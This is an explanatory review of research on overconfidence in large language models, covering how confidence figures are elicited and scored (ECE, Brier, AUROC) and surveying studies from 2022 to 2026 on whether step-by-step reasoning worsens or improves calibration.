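# Overconfidence and overestimation in large language models, and the dispute over whether reasoning makes them worse

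## What overconfidence means and how it is measured in a language model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can also write out a confidence figure for its answer, or a researcher can compute one from its output. The model is overconfident when that figure is, on average, higher than the share of its answers that are correct. Since 2022, researchers have reported overconfidence in many models, but they disagree about how reasoning step by step before answering affects it. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) reports that reasoning made models that take both images and text overconfident. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning improved how well models expressed their confidence. The two teams took their main confidence figures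 from different sources and scored them differently.

### Three things called overconfidence

Psychologists used the word "overconfidence" for three different things before it was applied to language models. Moore and Healy (2008) distinguished them in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, using a ten-question quiz as their running example. Overestimation is believing that one's own performance is better than it is, as when a student thinks he got five questions right but got three. Overplacement is an exaggerated belief that one does better than others, as when a student thinks hers was the best score in the class but half the class beat it. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's answer is true. Researchers usually test for it by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a figure such as the length of the Nile. These ranges contain the right figure less than half the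 time.

People who overestimate their own scores do not necessarily overplace themselves relative to others. Moore and Healy report that on hard tasks people overestimate their scores but think they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their scores but rank themselves too high. Moore and Healy's explanation, which does not assume vanity, is that people have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about other people's. Their estimates of both are therefore pulled toward what they expected beforehand, and their estimates of others are pulled further.

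Much of the research measures confidence one question at a time, by asking how sure the respondent is that an answer is correct. Moore and Healy found that roughly 74% of studies of overestimation used this format, and they object that it makes overestimation and overprecision "one and the same". In their theory, a person assigns probabilities to the scores she might have got. She overestimates if the mean of this distribution is too high, and she is overprecise if the distribution is too narrow. On a single question, the score can only be 0 or 1. If she gives probability *p* to being right, the mean is *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so *p* determines both. If her confidence rises from 70% to 95%, her expected score rises from 0.70 to 0.95 and the variance falls from 0.21 to about 0.05.

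Over a set of ten questions, overestimation and overprecision can occur separately. Someone who is certain that she got only three right when she got seven is overprecise but underestimates her score. To distinguish the two, a researcher has to ask for an estimate of the total score and for the certainty about that estimate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) applies this point to language models. A study that collects confidence only for individual answers can show overconfidence only in the general sense.

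### Chain of thought and reasoning models

Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. An ordinary chat model will produce it if told to work step by step. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before answering; OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. Yoon and colleagues describe reasoning models as also trying alternative approaches, checking results and backtracking, and using phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" that ordinary models rarely produce. Some models can answer with or without reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, skips its reasoning if the reply opens with an empty thinking block, so researchers can compare the same model in both modes.

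The reasoning budget is the amount of reasoning text, in tokens or effort levels, that a model may write before it answers. Researchers can set it by directly controlling the length of the thinking phase, a technique called budget forcing. A larger budget does not necessarily improve the answer. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models' shorter chains were more often correct.

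### Where the confidence figure comes from

Stated confidence is the figure or phrase a model writes when the prompt asks how confident it is. Some prompts ask for a probability between 0 and 1. Yoon and colleagues offered ten bands, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain", and Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, asked only for "certain" or "uncertain". The method needs only a prompt, so it works with commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot see, and it adds little computation to a single run. Its weakness is that the stated confidence depends on the prompt's wording. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tested equivalent prompts on two models while holding the answers fixed, and the change of prompt alone moved between 4.0% and 9.1% of the answers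 across an 80% confidence line.

Answer probability comes from the step before any token appears. At each position a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the researcher reads off the one that belongs to the answer. For a multiple-choice question this is the probability of a single letter. Longer answers need a rule for combining tokens, since multiplying their probabilities punishes length. A common choice is the geometric mean over the *T* tokens of the answer:

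$$p_{\text{answer}} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T}$$

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6. The method requires token probabilities, and many companies withhold some or all of them. Michael and colleagues could get none from OpenAI's o3, and GPT-4o gave them probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position.

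Sampled agreement doesn't require such access. The researcher runs the same question *K* times with some randomness switched on and calculates the share of runs that give the most common answer. Welch and colleagues used ten runs, which takes ten times as much computation as a single run. That is a considerable amount when every run includes a long chain of thought.

Suppose a model picks option B and writes that it is 90% sure. The model gave the letter B a probability of 0.99 when generating it, and it picks B in six of ten reruns. The three confidence figures, 90%, 99% and 60%, differ without any measurement error because they describe different things. The 99% describes how predictable the letter was given the preceding text, the 60% describes how stable the choice is across runs, and the 90% is what the model wrote when asked for a number. None of them is necessarily the probability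 that B is correct, so each has to be checked separately against the answer key.

Ni and colleagues compared stated confidence with answer probability in four models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation. Across individual answers, the rank correlation between the two was between 0.13 and 0.38, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. When they sorted the answers into ten groups and averaged within each, the correlation was mostly far higher, up to 0.95. So in most of their tests the two measures rose and fell together across groups of answers, but they could differ widely on a single question.

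The probability a model assigns to an answer also depends on the text that precedes it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, without any reasoning before the answer. They held each answer fixed and changed only the text in front of it. The mean answer probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked the model to state its confidence. The probability after the bare question was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and question set, while the probability after the original prompt was above accuracy in all 20. A model can therefore look underconfident or overconfident on the same answers, depending on which prompt the researcher uses to measure the probability. This seems to me the most awkward result for the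 view that answer probability is the model's real confidence and stated confidence is a distortion of it.

Chain of thought changes that preceding text more than any prompt does. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer must be C", the model is almost certain to answer C, whether or not C is right. Welch and colleagues call this implicit answer conditioning. It can begin early in the reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), Gemma 4 often settled on its final answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, while gpt-oss-20b took 43% to 68%. Sampled agreement largely avoids the problem because the model writes new reasoning on each run and may reach a different answer.

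Agreement across reruns can also miss errors, because every run draws on the same training and can repeat the same misconception. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of finance questions, found that 19% of all answers from the small model Qwen3-8B were unanimous across eight runs and wrong, compared with 5% for Llama-3.1-8B. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a positive but weak link between agreement and correctness. For two of the models it tested, including GPT-4.1, about half of the answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong.

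### Scoring confidence against accuracy

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Confidence figures need to be scored for calibration whatever their source, but developers seldom publish the scores. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

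The basic measure of overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 80 answers at 95% confidence and gets 60 right, and it gives 20 answers at 65% confidence and gets 8 right. Its mean confidence is (80 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.65) / 100, or 89%, and its accuracy is 68%, so it is overconfident by 21 percentage points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) makes the same comparison within bands of confidence, called bins, and averages the gaps by the size of the bins:

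$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here *N* is the total number of answers, *n* is the number in bin *m*, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. The answers given with 95% confidence are right 75% of the time, a gap of 0.20, and those given with 65% confidence are right 40% of the time, a gap of 0.25. The first group makes up 80% of the answers and the second 20%, so ECE is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.21.

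The Brier score drops the bins and takes the squared distance between each confidence *c* and its outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer at 95% confidence has a squared error of 0.0025, and a wrong one has a squared error of 0.9025. At 65% confidence, the squared errors are 0.1225 and 0.4225. The squared errors for the 100 answers add up to 24.25, which gives an average score of about 0.24. The 20 wrong answers at 95% account for 18.05 of the 24.25.

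AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, concerns ranking alone. It is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

The 68 right and 32 wrong answers form 2,176 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 60 × 12 = 720 of them, and 60 × 20 + 8 × 12 = 1,296 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (720 + 648) / 2,176, or about 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

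Small changes to the example bring out what each measure misses.

| Case | Mean confidence minus accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Every confidence 20 points lower | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 68% confidence on every answer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| As above, but all 20 answers at 65% are right | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

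Lowering every confidence by 20 points nearly eliminates the overconfidence but leaves AUROC unchanged, so AUROC cannot detect a model that is uniformly overconfident. By contrast, a model that gives every answer 68% confidence and is right 68% of the time has a perfect ECE, even though its confidence doesn't help a user pick out the wrong answers.

In the last row, the model is overconfident in its 95% answers and underconfident in its 65% answers. These errors partly cancel in the plain difference, which drops to 9 points, while ECE rises to 0.23. ECE has no sign, so ECE alone does not show which way a model errs. It also depends on the bins. With all 100 answers in one bin, the errors would partly cancel and ECE would be 0.09. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. When Kim and Kang swapped one way of estimating ECE for another, the gap between stated confidence and answer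 probability changed by at most 0.027, compared with 0.287 when they changed the text before the answer.

The Brier score mixes calibration and ranking in a single number. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. For the 100 answers, the calibration part adds 0.0445. Resolution, which measures how well the confidence figures separate better answers from worse, subtracts 0.0196. Uncertainty adds 0.2176, which is accuracy times the error rate (0.68 × 0.32) and does not depend on the confidence figures. A model that gets more questions right can therefore improve its Brier score even if its confidence figures are no better at identifying wrong answers.

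Accuracy affects ECE and the plain difference too. If reasoning raised this model's right answers from 68 to 80 and left its mean confidence at 89%, its overconfidence would fall from 21 points to 9. For this reason, Kim and Kang recommend reporting a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE.

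## The first reports that models state too much confidence, 2022 to 2024

The earliest results were fairly encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in the right format. For open-ended questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer and then judge whether it was true, using the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence. This worked well across a varied set of tasks, and better still when the model saw several of its own attempts before judging one of them. The researchers also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would know the answer. The predicted probabilities rose when the prompt included a relevant source or a hint, but they were less well calibrated on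 new kinds of task.

A model that assigns sensible probabilities to its answers doesn't necessarily state sensible ones in words. Two months earlier, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) had shown in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that a model could learn to do this. They trained GPT-3 to give a numerical answer and a confidence figure for elementary mathematics problems. They chose mathematics partly because GPT-3's abilities there differ so much from people's that copying human expressions of doubt would not help. The stated figures were reasonably calibrated, even on types of problem that differed from the training set, and GPT-3 was not just repeating its token probabilities in words. But because GPT-3 had been trained to state its confidence, the study didn't show what a model without that training would write.

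In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, without extra training, how confident they were in their answers. The models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling them repeatedly, though confidence that is better calibrated can still be too high.

Tian and colleagues also ran an early test of chain of thought, on GPT-3.5 only. They used a two-stage prompt, which asks for the answer first and the confidence afterwards. ECE was slightly lower with reasoning than without it, but higher than with a simpler prompt that asked for the answer and confidence together. They concluded that chain of thought did not improve the calibration of stated confidence.

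### A wider test with a worse result

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested five models: GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA 2 (70 billion parameters) and Vicuna (13 billion parameters, built on the original LLaMA). They used eight sets of questions covering common sense, arithmetic, dates, counting, law and business ethics. The basic prompt asked for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100, and it forbade any explanation, so the model couldn't write out its working. In the paper's example, the question asks how many bolts of fibre a robe takes in total if it needs 2 blue and half that much white, and the model replies "3, 85%".

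Most of the confidence figures the models gave were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was far below the stated confidence in each band. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating the way people talk about confidence. Telling ChatGPT that it was "a cautious GPT" rather than "a confident GPT" made almost no difference. The ECE was 0.28 with the cautious prompt and 0.27 with the confident one.

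Averaged over the eight sets, ECE was 0.52 for GPT-3, 0.46 for Vicuna, 0.44 for LLaMA 2, 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for GPT-4. Average AUROC ranged from 0.51 for GPT-3 to 0.63 for GPT-4, so even GPT-4's confidence scores were a poor guide to which of its answers were wrong.

### What reasoning did to stated confidence in 2023

Xiong and colleagues then told GPT-3.5, an ordinary chat model, to analyse each question step by step before giving its answer and confidence. The table shows their results on five of the sets, without and with chain of thought. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the sum of accuracy and ECE.

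| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 28% → 80.3% | 0.66 → 0.10 | 0.65 → 0.55 | 94% → 90% |
| Date Understanding | 47% → 73.2% | 0.48 → 0.23 | 0.65 → 0.57 | 95% → 96% |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 65.8% → 67.9% | 0.26 → 0.22 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 92% → 90% |
| Professional law | 45.5% → 51.7% | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.50 → 0.49 | 90% → 89% |
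| Business ethics | 67% → 61% | 0.23 → 0.30 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 90% → 91% |

ECE fell on four datasets and rose on business ethics, the only one where accuracy fell. AUROC dropped clearly on mathematics and dates, rose on common sense and barely changed on the other two, so it did not follow accuracy in the same way.

The sums in the last column help to explain this. Each sum equals the model's mean confidence if the model is overconfident in every band, and is an upper limit on it otherwise. The sums all lie between 89% and 96%, and reasoning changed none of them by more than about four points. So GPT-3.5 seems to have stated roughly the same confidence with or without reasoning, while its accuracy changed.

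Xiong and colleagues give much the same explanation. In their clearest case, GPT-4 with chain of thought solved 93.6% of GSM8K problems correctly and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was an excellent 0.064, but its stated confidence could not be used to identify the 6.4% of answers that were wrong.

The paper's GPT-3 results allow a second comparison, though the figures with and without chain of thought are in separate tables. With chain of thought, GPT-3's ECE fell from 0.83 to 0.47 on mathematics, from 0.82 to 0.37 on dates and from 0.42 to 0.30 on common sense, but rose from 0.48 to 0.53 on law and from 0.32 to 0.41 on business ethics. Accuracy plus ECE with chain of thought totalled between 97% and 100% on all five sets, which suggests that GPT-3 stated almost complete certainty regardless of the question.

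Reasoning reduced overconfidence where it produced more right answers, mostly on questions about mathematics and dates, but it did not make the models' stated confidence more informative. These results therefore don't support a simple claim that reasoning makes models either more or less overconfident.

Chain of thought was also one of four prompting methods that Xiong and colleagues compared on GPT-3.5. In another, Multi-Step, the model states its confidence in each step of its reasoning, and the researchers multiply the figures together. In Top-K, which they took from Tian and colleagues, the model gives several guesses with a probability for each. The following averages over the five sets were calculated from the paper's separate results.

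| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | 51% | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Chain of thought | 67% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Multi-Step | 64% | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Top-K | 45% | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Multi-Step lowers confidence partly because it multiplies the confidence of each step. Five steps at 95% each give 77%, even if the model is no less certain of the answer. Compared with chain of thought, Multi-Step had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) on law, 0.27 versus 0.37, but a higher one on GSM8K, 0.22 versus 0.10.

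Asking GPT-3.5 for alternative answers, as Top-K does, seems to have made it state less confidence, which asking it to reason did not. Top-K's accuracy was lower than the basic prompt's on four sets and the same on the fifth, so its lower ECE must have come from lower stated confidence. Xiong and colleagues' explanation that all three methods reduced ECE largely by raising accuracy therefore can't be right for Top-K. On GSM8K, its accuracy plus ECE was only 42%. The paper is inconsistent, since another table gives Top-K an ECE of 0.40 on both GSM8K and dates, rather than 0.20 and 0.26. Those figures would put its average ECE level with chain of thought's, but its stated confidence would still be well below the usual 90%.

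No method was best in every case. On GPT-4, the most consistent gains came from a fifth method, Self-Probing, in which the model rates its answer in a separate session.

Agreement among sampled answers identified errors better than stated confidence did. When Xiong and colleagues measured agreement over five runs of the chain-of-thought prompt on GPT-3.5, AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.55 to 0.93. Across the five datasets, AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.73 and ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.19. The separate chains of reasoning disagreed more often when the answer was wrong, but the confidence stated at the end of a single chain reflected little of this difference.

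### Stated confidence against answer probability

In 2024 Ni and colleagues compared stated confidence with answer probability on questions that people had typed into Google. They measured overconfidence as the share of all answers that the model labeled "certain" but got wrong. The rate was 53% for Llama 2 7B, 30% for Mistral 7B, 45% for GPT-3.5 Instruct and 42% for ChatGPT. Llama 2 labeled 81% of its answers certain and answered 30% of the questions correctly.

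The rates fell to between 4% and 13% when Ni and colleagues measured confidence by answer probability instead of the model's words. Part of this improvement comes from the method, because only the probability measure was tuned using the correct answers. Sorting probabilities into "certain" and "uncertain" requires a cut-off, and Ni and colleagues chose the one that best matched right and wrong answers on a fifth of the questions, set aside for this purpose.

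Llama 2 was wrong 70.4% of the time, so marking every answer "uncertain" would have been right in 70.4% of cases. The tuned probabilities were only slightly better, at 72.5%. They also marked correct answers as uncertain in 22% of all cases, compared with 2% for stated confidence. The case for answer probability is stronger in ChatGPT, where the tuned probabilities scored 67.4% and marking everything uncertain would have scored 57.7%.

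Ni and colleagues also asked who celebrities' parents were, then reversed the questions by naming the parent and asking for a child. ChatGPT got 58% of the original questions right and 13% of the reversed ones. Its share of "uncertain" replies rose from 23% to 56%, but the share of answers that were certain and wrong stayed about the same, at 29% and 31%, because its caution increased roughly as much as its errors.

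The correlation between a model's stated confidence and the probability it assigns to its answer may have grown stronger over successive models. Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, asked models to rate their answers on a six-point scale from "very certain" to "very uncertain". The rank correlation between the two was about zero for an early version of GPT-3, between 0.25 and 0.40 for a later version trained on human feedback, and 0.42 on average for GPT-4. For two small open models, Phi-2 and Zephyr-7B, it was between −0.14 and 0.15.

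### Asking a model to think again

*Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 kept their answers when asked to reconsider. It used this as a measure of confidence because a person who is sure of an answer usually sticks to it. The main tests were 187 yes-or-no questions about causes and 250 arguments to classify as valid or invalid. The models answered briefly, without reasoning, and then received the prompt "Please think again carefully".

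On the arguments, GPT-4o changed 18% of its answers, GPT-4 Turbo 88% and Mistral 98%. With only two options, every change makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, so Mistral's accuracy fell from 68% to 33%. GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 66% to 45%, while GPT-4o's rose from 62% to 66%.

The models' stated confidence on these arguments was unrelated to this behaviour. In separate sessions, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo scored every answer 100, and Mistral scored 79% of its answers 100 and the rest 95. On the questions about causes, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral gave scores of 95 or more to about four answers in five. Those answers were right 72% and 71% of the time, respectively, hardly more often than the models' answers overall. GPT-4o's scores tracked accuracy more closely. It gave 95 or more to 40% of its answers, and 80% of those were right, compared with 60% of the others.

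Willingness to change an answer is a doubtful measure of confidence. Being told to think again can suggest that the first answer was wrong, and a model trained to be agreeable may change its answer for that reason. Pawitan and Holmes tested this with a second prompt, which explained that they always ask the model to double-check. On the questions about causes, Mistral's rate of changed answers fell from 87% to 71%. When the same prompt followed a request for a confidence score, the rate fell to 1%. The questions were the same in each case, so most of the difference must come from the conversation rather than from Mistral's knowledge of causes. Pawitan and Holmes conclude that these models have no "internally coherent sense of confidence".

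They also tried a reasoning method called Self-Discover, in which the model chooses from a list of reasoning techniques, builds a plan and follows it. With this method, GPT-4 Turbo changed 20% of its answers to the questions about causes, down from 61%, and Mistral changed 45%, down from 87%. The accuracy of their first answers rose only slightly, from 70% to 71% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 68% to 72% for Mistral. GPT-4o changed slightly more of its answers, 22% instead of 17%.

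Reasoning made two of the three models keep their answers much more often, with little gain in accuracy. This looks like an early sign of the effect that later studies reported, but it is hard to call it overconfidence. Without reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo kept only 39% of its answers even though 70% were right, and giving up so many correct answers was also a fault. Mistral's result is more worrying, because all the answers it kept without reasoning were right, while only 72% of those it kept with Self-Discover were.

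### Small models in 2026

Most of the models in these studies are now several generations old, but small open models still tend to state near-certainty. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models of 3 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek lines on 524 trivia questions. On average, the models stated at least 95% confidence on 91.7% of their answers, with rates for individual models ranging from 72.4% to 96.8%. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never stated confidence below 50%.

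Cacioli argues that this is worse than poor calibration. A researcher can correct a stated confidence of 90% that should be 70%, but can't recover differences that the model never expressed. Average confidence across models still fell on harder questions, with a correlation of 0.50, so it carried some information about difficulty. AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.68, and it depended on the few answers below the ceiling.

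One of the seven, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1, wrote out its reasoning before answering. It too failed Cacioli's test of whether the confidence figures were usable. Its stated confidence tended to be lower when its reasoning was longer (a correlation of −0.36 after adjusting for question difficulty). This could mean that long reasoning lowers confidence, or that the model writes more when a question is hard for it.

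The study used one short prompt for numerical confidence and always took the model's most likely output. With a second prompt, which used ten verbal categories, five models got fewer than 5% of the questions right. As Cacioli quotes it, that prompt asks for a rating of "the answer above" without asking for an answer, which may explain the low scores. Cacioli also notes that other researchers found more varied confidence in the larger Gemma 3 27B, so the result may not extend far beyond small models.

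Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found the same overconfidence in Gemma 3 4B. On 1,000 trivia questions, the model stated at least 95% confidence in 97.7% of its answers and got 57.2% right. The uncertainty of its first answer token separated right from wrong answers better than its stated confidence did (AUROC 0.70 versus 0.55).

Cacioli then tried to train the model to give better confidence figures, much as Lin and colleagues had done with GPT-3. The target confidence for each question depended on how many of ten sampled answers were right. The first attempt left out questions that the model usually got wrong, so nearly every training example had a target of 95%, and AUROC fell to 0.51. An unplanned second attempt included those questions and raised AUROC to 0.77, but lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. The model now gave 95% confidence on about half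 its answers, and 77% of those were right. It gave 5% on nearly all the others, of which 22% were right.

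## Models and people given the same kind of test

People are overconfident too, so a model that states 95% confidence but gets 60% of answers right may only be repeating a human habit. Three research teams studied this with methods from the psychology of judgment, but only one gave people and models the same questions. Two of the three also looked for the hard-easy effect, a well-known pattern in which people are overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones.

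### The same questions for people and models

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five models on questions designed to require reasoning instead of recall. They took facts from Wikidata, a database of linked facts, and used a logic program to derive new ones. For example, if one place lies in a second and the second lies in a third, the first lies in the third. After checking the relations by hand, they had GPT-4o turn the derived facts into 10,000 yes-or-no questions. They prompted each model to think step by step, pick an answer, and then estimate the probability that the answer was right.

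All five models overestimated their chance of being right, by between 20% and 60% according to the paper's abstract. The results show that these are percentage points. OpenAI's o1, the best of the five, stated 95% confidence and got 73% right, a gap of 22 points. GPT-3.5 stated 94% and got 35% right, a gap of 59 points. Relative to their accuracy, o1's confidence was 30% too high and GPT-3.5's almost 170% too high.

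GPT-3.5's score is oddly low, because guessing on yes-or-no questions should get about half of them right. Even if it had stated 50% confidence every time, it would have been overconfident by 15 points. Some of the questions probably led it to wrong answers.

For the human comparison, Sun and colleagues picked 2,000 of the questions and checked them for ambiguity. The main analysis covers 545 people recruited online, who each answered ten questions and had a financial incentive to report their confidence honestly. The table gives results on these 2,000 questions, with each figure rounded separately. The last two columns come from a line Sun and colleagues fitted to accuracy and confidence.

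| | Correct | Stated confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Accuracy at 100% confidence | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 | 81% | 0.52 |
| o1 | 81% | 96% | 15 | 92% | 2.61 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 26 | 84% | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | 24 | 84% | 1.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 95% | 33 | 64% | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | 60 | 42% | 1.49 |

People were about as accurate as GPT-4o and much less overconfident. They gave 50% confidence on nearly 35% of their answers. The people earned money for accurate confidence figures and the models did not, so the comparison is not quite even. The reasoning model, o1, was less overconfident than GPT-4o only because it got more questions right, as its stated confidence was slightly higher.

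The gradient shows how fast accuracy falls as confidence falls. The fitted line is

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1(c - 1)$$

where *c* is the stated confidence, β₀ is the accuracy at full confidence and β₁ is the gradient. Subtracting this from *c* gives the overconfidence at each level:

$$\text{overconfidence} = (1 - \beta_0) + (\beta_1 - 1)(1 - c)$$

If the gradient of accuracy against confidence is above 1, overconfidence grows as confidence drops. GPT-4o was overconfident by 16 points when it claimed 100% confidence. At 90%, the fitted line puts its accuracy at 57.5%, so its overconfidence doubles to about 33 points. For people, the same drop in confidence reduces overconfidence from 19 points to 14. When people said 50%, they were right 54% of the time, so they were slightly underconfident. Llama 3.2 is the only model with a gradient below 1.

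Sun and colleagues call this a strong form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know little fail to notice how little they know. A person asked about Roman history can recognize the subject and remember knowing little about it, but Sun and colleagues think a language model has no comparable way to detect what its training data left out.

The steep gradient can be explained by the narrow spread of GPT-4o's confidence figures, which had a standard deviation of about 6 points, compared with 20 for people. When a model's confidence varies only between 85% and 100%, each point corresponds to a large change in accuracy. Confidence accounted for 9% of the variance in whether GPT-4o's answers were right and 5% for people's. So GPT-4o's figures seem to have identified its errors at least as well as people's did, but they were too high and too close together. Some of the difference may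 arise because the 545 people each used the percentage scale in their own way.

A second experiment tested whether the models' overconfidence spreads to their users. People answered ten questions, saw an answer to each from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and could then revise their own. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy by 5.6 points and their overconfidence by 4.2 compared with a control group. When they also saw the model's stated confidence, accuracy rose by 7.1 points and overconfidence by 7.6. Of the two additional increases, only the one in overconfidence was statistically significant.

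### Asking for confidence without an answer

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, suspected that producing an answer interferes with judging it. Their method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, gives the model ten questions and asks it to estimate, without answering them, how many it could answer correctly. A separate prompt collects the answers as letters only. Neither prompt allows explanation, so the study can't show how reasoning affects confidence.

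One study tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on multiple-choice physics, chemistry and biology questions at high school, college and expert level. The fairest comparison is between two prompts that each cover ten questions and ask the model to estimate its score. The quiz prompt has the model answer the questions first, and the other leaves out the answers. Leaving them out reduced average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.25 to 0.14 for Llama 3, from 0.39 to 0.14 for Claude 3 and from 0.18 to 0.13 for GPT-4o.

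The paper also says that the method cut GPT-4o's average ECE by 58% compared with an ordinary prompt for one answer and its confidence. However, the column of averages swaps the two models' values, and the 58% reduction belongs to Claude 3. GPT-4o's separate scores give a reduction of 43%.

Nearly all of the improvement was on hard questions. On expert chemistry, where GPT-4o got less than 40% right, its ECE fell from 0.49 with the ordinary prompt to 0.16. On college biology, Llama 3 got 90% right with either method, but its ECE rose from 0.01 to 0.17 because its confidence was now lower than its accuracy. Xu and colleagues' method therefore caused part of the underconfidence they report on easy tasks.

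The same thing happened with 100 factual questions from SimpleQA. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o stated 87% confidence and got 31% right. With the answer-free prompt, it predicted 25% accuracy and got 36%. The paper gives an ECE of 0.06 for the second result, which can't be correct, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

Xu and colleagues conclude that models adjust their confidence to difficulty less than people do, and they describe the estimates of Llama 3 and Claude 3 as relatively flat. That seems too strong for Llama 3, whose accuracy and ECE imply that its average estimate fell from at least 73% on college biology to at most 51% on expert physics. Its accuracy fell much further, from 90% to 34%. The human figures come from Moore and Healy's quizzes, whose questions Xu and colleagues could not obtain, so people and models did not face the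 same difficulty.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, also suggests that models are only weakly sensitive to difficulty. They could identify the very hardest tasks, but below that level their difficulty ratings barely tracked their success rates. Adding a red herring hurt performance most on problems that the model had rated easy.

Xu and colleagues also had models answer the questions as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and separately estimate how many questions such a person could answer. Accuracy hardly changed with the role, which shows that telling a model to act as an expert doesn't give it an expert's accuracy. The estimates, however, were too high for experts and too low for laymen. Xu and colleagues call this overplacement and underplacement, but the labels are doubtful. The models were asked how well "A" would do,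 where A is an expert in physics, and it is reasonable to expect an expert to do well. The estimate looks wrong only because the researchers compared it with the score of a model playing the expert.

Giving the models personas defined by race, gender and age also changed their confidence. Llama 3 and Claude 3 underestimated their scores in all of these roles, while GPT-4o's estimates varied little between groups. The paper is inconsistent on some details. According to its introduction, Asian personas were more confident than others, but according to its conclusion, most models became underconfident when playing Asian personas.

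### Eleven models on six tests

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan before collecting data, which limits the freedom to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. They tested 11 models on six sets of questions:

- BoolQ, which has true-or-false trivia questions
- SciQ, which has multiple-choice science questions
- SAT-EN, reading comprehension from the American college entrance exam
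- LSAT-AR, logic puzzles from the law school entrance exam
- HaluEval, in which the model rates an answer that the researchers supply
- LifeEval, a new test about life expectancy

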